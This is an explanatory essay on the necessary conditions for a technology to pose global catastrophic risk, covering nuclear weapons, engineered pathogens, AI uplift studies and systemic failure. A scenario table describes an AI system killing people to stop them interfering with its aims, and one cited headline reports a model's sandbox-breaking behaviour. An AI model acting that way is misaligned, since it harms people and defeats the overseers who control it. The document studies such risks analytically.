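# Necessary conditions for a technology to pose a global catastrophic risk, and how to assess them

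## What counts as a global catastrophe, and what a necessary condition is

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of loss of life and well-being on a world scale. Researchers apply the term to natural events such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions, and to human inventions such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Few technologies pose such a risk. Builders used asbestos widely before anyone knew that it damaged health. It did serious harm but never endangered a large share of humanity. To explain why some technologies pose a global catastrophic risk and others don't, researchers look for necessary conditions, which are things that must be true of a technology, or of the society around it, before it can cause a global catastrophe.

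Whether a technology must be widely used before it can cause a global catastrophe matters for policy. If it must, governments can watch it spread and step in as the danger grows. If one laboratory or military command is enough, the number of users is a poor guide to the danger.

### Thresholds and neighbouring outcomes

A common benchmark for a global catastrophe is the death of a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people today. This is a rough guide to scale, since an event that killed 9 per cent of humanity would hardly belong in a different class.

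The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses another threshold, summarised in the forum post *Civilizational vulnerabilities*. He defines "civilizational devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts for over a decade. A long power failure might meet the economic threshold without meeting the one for deaths. In the United States, a 2022 law requires the government to assess global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years. RAND (2024), a research organisation that worked on the assessment, defines this risk in words rather than numbers, as the risk of incidents that could significantly harm or set back civilisation across the world. It classes human extinction separately, as existential risk.

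Extinction risk is the narrower risk that every human dies, and a global catastrophe can fall far short of that. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) considers a catastrophe that kills 99.9999 per cent of people. About 8,000 would survive, and extinction would follow only if they could not recover. A pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching submarine crews or isolated peoples, but it would have to reach both to kill everyone directly.

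Permanent loss of human control is a separate outcome, in which people might stay alive, even in comfort, but lose for good the power to decide or correct what happens to them. A death toll doesn't measure this loss, but Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes it, because it covers both the end of intelligent life from Earth and any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this definition sets the bar needlessly high, since it puts mass suffering across the planet in a lesser class whenever humanity survives it. The anchor of a tenth of humanity avoids that problem, but loss of control then needs a separate test.

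A costly but recoverable disaster falls below all these thresholds, even if its effects are global. For example, the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, causing billions of dollars in lost trade. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such economic losses to the literature on global systemic risk.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is something an outcome cannot happen without, while a sufficient condition guarantees the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as examples of necessary conditions, because human life cannot exist without them, though their presence alone does not produce people.

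Many things people call causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines experts who trace a house fire to an electrical short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. The short circuit was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the fire.

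The idea has a simple logical form. Let A stand for the short circuit, B for flammable material and C for a well-placed sprinkler. One route to the fire is then "A and B and not C". Other routes, such as one that begins with the oil stove, have their own members. The fire breaks out if and only if at least one set is complete:

(A and B and not C) or (D and E and F) or (G and H and I) or …

Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the fire. The short circuit is not necessary for the fire, because a necessary condition, such as oxygen, must appear in every sufficient set.

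Epidemiologists use the same scheme and draw the sets as "causal pies". *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) uses tuberculosis as an example. The bacterium *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* is a slice of every pie, so it is necessary, but it never fills a pie alone. Alcohol and overcrowding are slices of only some pies. In the paper's invented population of 400 people, the risk of active disease is 20 per cent for people with neither factor, 60 per cent for those who only drink, 70 per cent for those who only live in crowded homes, and 90 per cent for those with both. Alcohol triples the risk for people in uncrowded homes, but a fifth of the people with neither factor still fall ill. A factor can therefore deserve a great deal of attention without being necessary.

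A factor can also be essential to one route to an outcome and absent from another. According to an *Educational note* on types of causes, oral contraceptives and smoking may both belong to the set of factors that leads to a heart attack in a younger woman, while an older man may have a heart attack without either.

For technology, each set of conditions corresponds to a pathway, meaning one causal route from a technology to a global catastrophe. A condition can be necessary for one pathway without being necessary for technology in general. For example, wide use is necessary when the harm comes from the failure of a network on which billions of people depend, but not when a small group builds and releases a pathogen, because that harm doesn't depend on how many other people own the same laboratory equipment.

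This structure makes claims of necessity easier to refute than to establish, because one complete and credible pathway without the condition is enough to refute them. Establishing such a claim requires showing that the condition appears in every pathway, including those nobody has thought of yet. No modern technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so the pathways in dispute are largely hypothetical, and much of the argument is about whether a proposed counterexample leaves out a step.

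Mackie makes two further points that bear on such arguments. First, a condition in a set may have a substitute. For instance, attackers do not need access to a laboratory's stock of a dangerous virus if they can make the virus themselves. Second, the question "what causes this?" has no definite answer until someone specifies which cases are being compared. Among people in general, the cause of influenza includes the virus, but among people who have all been exposed to it, the cause is whatever makes some of them ill and not others. The comparison here is across all technologies, so a condition they all share, such as the existence of people to use them, cannot explain why some pose a global catastrophic risk and others do not.

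### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, so it depends on the people who might be harmed as well as on the source of danger. In terminology that an expert group recommended in 2016, the United Nations defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and other assets in places where a hazard may strike. Vulnerability consists of the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make them more susceptible to it. The UN definition of hazard excludes armed conflict, which has its own body of law, so research on global catastrophe has to use the word more broadly to include nuclear war.

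Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, illustrate the terms with an earthquake. The earthquake is the hazard. Buildings that would collapse in a tremor of that strength are vulnerable, and they are exposed if they stand in an earthquake zone. Liu and colleagues write the relation as a product:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula shows how the factors combine but can't be used to calculate a risk. Taken literally, it makes each factor necessary, because the product is zero whenever one factor is zero. The formula also fits a digital example. Liu and colleagues list Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in Intel chips, among the vulnerabilities of global infrastructure. An attacker's program would be the hazard, and the exposure would depend on how many important machines with these chips the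 program can reach.

Some hazards are so large that the other two factors hardly matter. Liu and colleagues mention a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes the Earth's surroundings unfit for life, in which case sturdier institutions would not help. They argue, though, that researchers have paid too much attention to spectacular hazards. A single overwhelming hazard is sufficient for disaster but not necessary, since a fragile society can also break down slowly under shocks that a sturdier one would survive. An assessment of the technology alone would miss those routes to disaster.

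### Critical systems, global spread and failed prevention

Hazard, exposure and vulnerability apply to a flooded village as well as to the world. A framework made for the global scale comes from Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), who break a catastrophe into three components:

- A threat pushes a critical system past its safe limits. A critical system is any system or process whose disturbance beyond a certain point could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The food supply, the climate and the workings of the human body all qualify.
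- Some mechanism spreads the harm around the world, so that it affects most people.
- People fail to prevent the harm or to limit it.

Their worked example is a large asteroid. Prevention fails because humanity lacks the technology to deflect it. The impact throws up dust, and the atmosphere acts as the spread mechanism by carrying it around the planet. The dust blocks sunlight for long enough to undermine food production everywhere, and people cannot overcome the loss. The food system is the critical system that fails. If any one component is missing, the outcome changes. A deflected asteroid does no harm. If the dust settled within one region, the disaster would be regional, and Avin and colleagues note that a regional crop failure falls far short of a global catastrophe. People could survive the dark years if they had enough stored food, or enough food that grows without sunlight.

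Spread can happen in several ways. Wind and ocean currents carry dust and toxins. Replicators, such as viruses, computer worms and, in a looser sense, ideas, spread by copying themselves. Human networks carry all of these further. For example, a pathogen can travel through airports, and a cyber attack can move between critical systems at the speed of digital communication. These kinds of spread can also combine, as when an ocean current carries a virus that infects fish.

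The spread of harm is therefore separate from the spread of the technology that causes it. Avin and colleagues group nuclear war with asteroid strikes and volcanic super-eruptions because all three could reduce the sunlight that reaches crops. In that scenario, the atmosphere would spread the harm from nuclear weapons worldwide, even if very few countries owned them.

The failures of prevention are human and occur at several levels. Avin and colleagues point to the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the industry also had to promote it. The accident was local, but the same conflict of interest could weaken control over a technology with global reach. Avin and colleagues also distinguish a pandemic that begins because governments spent too little on animal health checks from one that begins with a laboratory accident. Even if the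 disease were the same, different measures would have prevented each pandemic.

### Three defence layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use three layers of defence to explain why almost none of the many processes that harm people could end humanity. Prevention stops a catastrophe from beginning. People tend to abandon and discourage activities that hurt them, so to get past this layer a process must either need little human help or get around that tendency. Response keeps a catastrophe from growing to global size. To get past this layer, a process must hinder the response or have too much momentum for the response to stop it. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, because people live in scattered places, some with years of stored food, and a few survivors might rebuild.

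Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "resilience" for humanity's ability to survive and recover as a species. The word more often means the capacity to absorb harm, keep essential functions going and recover, which a hospital or a power grid can also have. The layers also matter for defining a necessary condition. To cause extinction, a risk must get past prevention, response and resilience, and the probability that it does so is the product of the chances of getting past each. To cause a global catastrophe, it need only get past prevention and response.

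For prevention, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort risks by how many people must take part in causing them. Natural risks require nobody, some human-made risks require only a few people, such as a company, a military unit or one individual, and others require the population of a major power or of the whole world. They put the boundary between few and many at roughly 100,000 to one million people, and think most plausible risks fall well above or well below that range.

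Knowledge and intention divide these groups further. When few people take part, they may be unaware of the danger, cause an accident that they knew was possible, or intend the harm. When many people take part, the harm may be hidden from them, as it once was with asbestos. They may also know of the harm and carry on because each gains from doing so, as with the burning of fossil fuels, or they may be at war. Risks that need many participants usually require an activity or technology to be in wide use. Risks that need few participants usually do not, but some still require many other people to depend on a technology. Ten people could attack a power grid, for example, but the attack would do great harm only because millions of others rely on the grid.

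At the response layer, catastrophes fall into three groups according to how the harm reaches global scale. Some harm is large from the start, as in an asteroid strike, so there is no smaller stage at which to respond. Some grows by leverage, in one or a few very large steps. Nuclear war is the main example, because a handful of people at the top of a chain of command can set off an enormous force. An attack on a weak point in global infrastructure would work similarly. Other harm cascades through many moderate steps, as in an epidemic where each patient infects several more. A cascade normally gives people more chances to intervene, and early action matters most when the growth is exponential.

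Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply both divisions to five scenarios.

| Scenario | Who must take part at the start | How the harm reaches global scale |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid strike causes a long winter | Nobody | Large from the start |
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Few people, who intend harm | Cascade |
| A false alarm triggers a nuclear war | Few people, by accident | Leverage |
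| A conventional proxy war turns nuclear | Many people, in a conflict | Leverage |
| An AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its aims | Few people, who do not foresee the harm | Leverage, or a fast cascade |

The two rows on nuclear war show why a technology can have more than one set of necessary conditions. A nuclear war started by a false alarm requires a faulty warning system and leaders prepared to launch on its evidence, while one that escalates from an existing conflict requires neither.

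### Adoption, diffusion and two kinds of speed

Invention is the creation of a working technology. Adoption is a decision by a person, firm, state or other organisation to use it, and diffusion is its spread through society as such decisions add up. Nuclear weapons have diffused little in the eight decades since their invention, and only nine states have them. Electricity has diffused into most homes and workplaces, but nuclear weapons pose the greater global catastrophic risk.

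"Speed" has two meanings in this debate, and they are easy to confuse. Adoption speed is how fast a technology comes into use, which can take months to decades. Propagation speed is how fast a failure or an attack spreads once it has begun, which can take seconds to months. The two can differ greatly for the same technology. For example, companies may take ten years to move their records onto one kind of software, and a worm that exploits a flaw in that software may then spread worldwide in a day.

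Slow adoption mainly helps prevention, because it gives people time to discover dangers, write rules and build safeguards while few depend on the technology. If damage propagates slowly, people have time to notice and contain it, which mainly helps response. Gradual adoption does not protect against a fast failure unless people use the time to prepare for one.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge whether harm spreads fast by comparing it with society's technical and institutional ability to react, which can improve. They suggest that sudden swings in share prices, driven by trading algorithms, may happen too quickly for people to interrupt. They add that a later study attributed most of these swings to single large orders, which would make them closer to leverage than to a cascade. Slow harm can also get past the response layer. A disease with a long incubation period spreads far before anyone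 recognises it, and people are bad at acting on damage that will appear only after generations.

### The conditions in dispute

A failing critical system, a means of global spread and a failure to stop the harm are requirements broad enough to fit an asteroid as well as a computer worm, and few people would dispute them. The disagreement concerns what a technology must be like to meet them. Five candidate conditions recur:

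- Breadth: people use the technology in many sectors, tasks and places, and use it deeply.
- Shared dependence: many users rely on the same supplier, component or network.
- Fast adoption: the technology comes into use faster than society can build defences.
- Control of physical systems: the technology can act on the material world, through weapons, machines, laboratories or infrastructure.
- Replacement of human work: the technology takes over so many tasks that firms and governments no longer need people to perform them.

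Views differ on whether a technology must spread through society and make people depend on it before it can cause a global catastrophe, or whether a few people or a single system could cause one without that. One view is that a technology need not be widespread, because a sufficiently destructive capability in a few hands can do the damage. A second is that harm becomes global only through shared and tightly connected systems, and a third is that the danger comes from the broad replacement of human work. A fourth, specific to AI, is that a system would need several rare abilities at once to cause a catastrophe, some of them physical. A fifth is that slow adoption gives society time to adapt.

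## The view that a destructive capability in a few hands is enough

If a single use of a technology could cause a global catastrophe, the number of owners matters only because each extra owner raises the chance of misuse or an accident.

The best-known version of the argument is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

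### Easy nuclear bombs

Bostrom's main thought experiment changes one fact of physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of the atomic bomb. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

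Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. Other physicists would have had the same idea, and he could not have persuaded them to stop publishing without telling them why. Governments could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world either. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who only wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

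In this scenario, easy nuclear bombs are dangerous because almost anyone could use one, even though very few people do. One person would still struggle to devastate civilisation, because they would have to build hundreds of bombs and take them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. The devastation comes from hundreds of people who each destroy a city.

Another pair of scenarios removes the need for wide access. It compares two weapons that are equally hard to make and differ only in how much harm one successful attack does. In the first scenario, five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, and Bostrom thinks that most cities might escape destruction. In the second, the same five people could spend the year making a biological agent that would kill billions after a single release. He expects that some group would probably destroy civilisation within a few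 years.

### Which conditions the argument needs

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing: states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
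- Limited global governance: states have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states pursue money, power and other ordinary interests, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four types of vulnerability, which depend on different features.

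| Type | Example | Who must act | Features it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs, or an easily made pathogen | From one small group to hundreds of individuals | Limited policing, and a few people with apocalyptic motives |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that the attacker could expect to survive | One or more powerful states | Limited global governance, and ordinary self-interest |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | A large share of humanity | Limited global governance, and ordinary self-interest |
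| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | One laboratory | None |

No feature appears in every row, so each of the three is necessary only for some pathways to technological catastrophe. A Type 1 vulnerability requires both the gap in policing and the destructive motive. Weak global governance can matter too, because if one release could kill billions, a single state that failed to police its own residents would endanger everyone. Closing the gap in policing would take something close to constant surveillance of the whole population, which Bostrom acknowledges could help despots stay in power.

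Type 2b is an exception to the claim that a few hands are enough. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a little money but devastates civilisation if half the world's people take it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt that many. Wide use is necessary here, because a few thousand people taking the same action would do little harm.

Type 0 requires neither wide use nor bad intentions. American scientists calculated that their 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. If the physics had been different and they had made a mistake as large as the one at Castle Bravo, a single test would have ended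 human life. Policing and treaties would not have prevented a test that everyone believed to be safe, so Type 0 does not fit well into a hypothesis about semi-anarchy.

### Nuclear weapons and pathogens

Nuclear weapons are the clearest real case of a technology in few hands. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. Of these, 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads.

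The danger can also grow while the number of owners stays the same, so counting nuclear-armed states can miss changes in the risk. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the usable stockpile grew by about 130 warheads in a year, though no new state joined the nine that have nuclear weapons. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

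Nuclear weapons are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a technology must be widely used to threaten the world. They could kill people who do not own, use or rely on them. The death toll of a nuclear war would depend heavily on any famine that followed, but not on whether more countries had acquired the bomb.

"A few hands" can mean a few governments with enormous resources or a few people with very little, and nuclear weapons are evidence only for the first. Building a large arsenal takes the industry of a state, and no group other than a state is known to have had a nuclear weapon. The people at the top of a nuclear chain of command have the leverage that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe only because many thousands of others built the weapons.

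The incentives of those few governments matter as much as their number. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could strike back after a surprise attack, partly because an attacker had little chance of finding all of the other side's missile submarines. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side struck first might then survive almost unharmed, and mutual fear could push both towards war. The risk would be far higher even though the same two states owned the same weapons.

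A self-spreading pathogen fits the other meaning of "a few hands". The number of warheads an attacker has built and can deliver limits the damage from nuclear weapons, whereas a pathogen copies itself and travels with the people it infects. Its makers would need no stockpile, missiles or army, and one release could be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

Whether a few people could cause a global catastrophe with a pathogen depends on the pathogen, the response, and whether new biological techniques help attackers or defenders more. Bostrom stipulates that five semi-skilled people could make a pathogen that kills billions, but nobody has shown that such a team could do this.

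### The arithmetic of access

A simple formula relates the number of capable actors to the risk. Suppose that n actors each have the same yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that they act independently. The chance that a given actor causes no catastrophe in a year is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

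Two hypothetical cases show how the number of actors (n) trades off against each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe (p). Nine actors with a 1 per cent chance each produce a yearly risk of 8.6 per cent, as do 90,000 actors with a one-in-a-million chance each. A technology can therefore be dangerous because it is widely accessible or because a handful of owners are each fairly likely to use it.

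The independence assumption ignores how actors influence one another. A nuclear-armed state's chance of launching depends on what the others do. A first terrorist attack might inspire imitators, raising p for everyone else, or provoke a crackdown that lowers it.

Actors can also succeed or fail together because they all rely on the same method. Over 50 years, the formula gives the 90,000 actors a 99 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the weapon cannot work and p is zero for everyone, and an even chance that p is two in a million. The average p is still one in a million, but the risk over 50 years falls to about 50 per cent. But if the method works, several groups are likely to succeed.

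A similar uncertainty limits the benefit of having fewer dangerous people. Under the formula, halving the number of actors almost halves a small risk. Bostrom thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would more plausibly cut the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be, so devastation might require one willing person or many thousands. Halving the number of willing people helps only if it takes their number below what devastation requires.

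The number of capable actors may also grow as equipment becomes cheaper. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, model this for technologies such as synthetic biology. They estimate from the distribution of wealth in the United States that halving the price of a device roughly triples the number of people who can afford it. They assume that the number of capable actors doubles about every two years and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. In their model, the accumulated probability of catastrophe rises from 1.4 to 98.7 per cent within ten years. They call this period a "dangerous decade" and suggest that it could start as early as the 2020s. Making each actor's yearly chance ten times smaller delays the rise by only about five years.

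The paper is a draft, with unanswered queries still in its equations, and its numbers overstate the speed of the rise. The function behind these results multiplies the number of actors by 2.7 every two years instead of doubling it. It also applies the final number of actors to all the earlier years, when there were fewer. If the number doubles every two years and each year's calculation uses that year's number, the same rise takes about 16 years.

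Even after that correction, exponential growth in n eventually makes a catastrophe likely for any fixed p above zero. The assumption that p stays fixed as new people gain access is weaker. Shovelain and Turchin deliberately leave motives out of the model and give the thousandth owner of a machine the same chance of causing a catastrophe as the first. They also note that a smaller disaster might halt technological progress before a larger one became possible.

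### Whether AI widens access to biological harm

AI could raise n by letting untrained people do work that once required a specialist, and could raise p by making existing specialists more effective.

The best evidence on untrained people comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked individually on tasks that model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The developers' safety filters were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without them.

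Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. On one core task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

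So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models were also from mid-2025 and are now several generations old.

Novices gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those with AI also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The gap between the two studies' results suggests that a lack of practical skill holds novices back more than a lack of information does. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

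The laboratory result surprised most forecasters. Before it came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. After respondents learned the true figure, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The survey defined a large outbreak as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, which is far below the threshold for a global catastrophe.

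Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical future trial in which 25 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of those without it. Given that result, the forecasters' median estimate rose to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold increase in novices' success roughly doubled the forecast risk, which suggests the forecasters thought much of the danger came from other sources.

Trained people are one possible source, and the trial did not test them. One of its co-authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), notes that it covered only one threat, a novice working in a laboratory, and that studies of expert teams designing new weapons would be much harder to run. Bostrom's hypothetical team, with five semi-skilled members and a year to work, also differs from the participants.

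Developers consider both groups in their assessments. The AI company Anthropic uses a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In June 2026 it treated its model Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 between the same thresholds, again with some uncertainty. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

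These assessments rely partly on slow tests with human participants, as MCNAIR points out in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision. The results are often out of date by the time they appear. According to METR, four new leading models came out while the novice trial was running.

Developers can restrict access to capable models, so these models do not automatically put the capability in many hands. The most widely available version of Anthropic's November 2026 model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that organisations must apply for the less restricted version. Such limits keep the capability in few hands only if they work and other developers have similar ones. In Zhang's study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting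 sensitive information despite the safeguards.

### Materials, skill and motive

A person with complete instructions would still need materials and a working laboratory. Hong and colleagues supplied both in their trial, which removed two obstacles that a real attacker would face. Bostrom agrees that controlling materials can work, and suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service instead of selling the machines. Nuclear weapons have spread so little largely because their key materials are hard to produce. But this kind of control fails when the ingredients are already widely available, as glass and batteries are in the thought experiment.

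Practical skill is another important barrier, a view the novice trial supports. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study of Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience, defines real uplift as making an untrained person competent in practical skills. By that standard, a correct answer on a screen is only weak evidence of uplift.

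This barrier keeps n small but does much less to restrain people who already have the skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, let experts test and refine far more designs. It adds that automating laboratory work may become possible, which would weaken the barrier for novices too.

Motive may be the rarest requirement for a catastrophe. Bostrom accepts that only someone with very unusual values would release a doomsday pathogen at great personal sacrifice and risk. He replies that such people exist, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. Neither caused a global catastrophe, which also shows that motive alone is far from enough. So far, very few people have both wanted mass destruction and been able to achieve it, and wider access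 would increase that number only if some of the newly capable people had that motive.

States have more skill and money than cults, and often different aims. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases in which researchers, some in state-backed groups, sought Claude's help with potentially dangerous work. One had links to a military research institute. Despite the article's title, the cases don't establish that anyone meant to build a weapon, because research on vaccines and treatments often uses the same methods.

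An engineered pathogen could escape by accident from a laboratory whose staff were trying to prevent disease, so p would be above zero even if nobody wanted to cause harm. Better staff screening would make an attack less likely, but an escape would still become more likely as more laboratories did dangerous work.

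## The view that catastrophe needs shared, tightly connected systems

A power grid can cause deaths just by failing, because millions of people rely on it. Many researchers argue that technologies threaten the world mainly through the people and systems that depend on them and the links that carry a failure from one system to the next. If they are right, the number of people who could not manage without a technology matters more to its risk than the number who could misuse it.

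The case for this view rests on people's dependence on shared systems for food. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* that new crop varieties, manufactured fertiliser and farm machinery greatly raised harvests in the twentieth century, and that most people now need them to survive. Production also relies increasingly on a few companies, countries and staple grains. If something the whole food system needs failed for long enough, people could starve on every continent even if no one used a weapon.

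Defenders of this view can also answer the example of nuclear weapons. If a nuclear war led to a worldwide famine, many of its victims would die because a shared food supply had failed. Arnscheidt and colleagues conclude that almost all global catastrophic risk works through the "global system", meaning the worldwide network of economic, social and political relations and the materials that flow through it. But the famine's victims would have depended on the food supply, not on nuclear weapons, so a catastrophe can require shared dependence even if nobody depends on the technology that starts it.

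### Complexity and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of why connected systems fail. The book grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A control-room light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

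Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen sooner or later in systems that meet two conditions:

- Interactive complexity: parts of the system affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand.
- Tight coupling: one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with few reserves or substitutes, so people have little time or slack to stop a failure from passing on.

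Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way a system is built, not because they are frequent. They require both complexity and tight coupling. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops the others from working. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can foresee most of the ways it might fail. A burst dam can still kill thousands of people, so Perrow's conditions are necessary for normal accidents but not for disasters in general. They are not sufficient for a large disaster either, since Three Mile Island met both and the public received little radiation.

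Researchers on high-reliability organisations, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. Among other cases, they studied aircraft carrier flight decks, where jets land in quick succession among fuel and weapons. Perrow had argued that complex systems need local discretion and tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and that no organisation can have both. The Berkeley group found that carrier crews switch between the two. They follow the chain of command in routine work, but in an emergency they defer to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can halt a landing.

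In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls, some involving the safeguards themselves, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the Berkeley group. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near an American early-warning radar base in Greenland. Its crew was there as a backup to report whether the base had come under attack. If the crash had caused a nuclear explosion, it could have been mistaken for such an attack.

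The research on high-reliability organisations is good evidence that skilled management can make normal accidents rare, but weaker evidence about the world as a whole. An aircraft carrier has one captain and a crew that trains regularly, whereas nobody commands the world's food, power and communication networks together or can rehearse their collapse.

### How a local failure spreads

Helbing (2013), in *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, applies similar reasoning to global networks. He defines systemic risk as the risk that failures in a network will trigger each other instead of happening independently. The risk is even higher when different networks rely on each other, as electricity and communications do. He calls this "hyper-risk".

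A cascade takes hold when damage spreads faster than the damaged parts recover. Helbing illustrates this with a simulated epidemic among 2,500 sites on a grid, a few of which also have links to distant sites. Each healthy site adds one unit to a common budget at every step, and each recovery uses 80 units. Infected sites keep recovering until the budget runs out, and then the infection spreads explosively. The simulation is too simple to predict any real event, but it shows why a late response can fail where an early one would have worked, since the damage destroys the resources needed for repairs.

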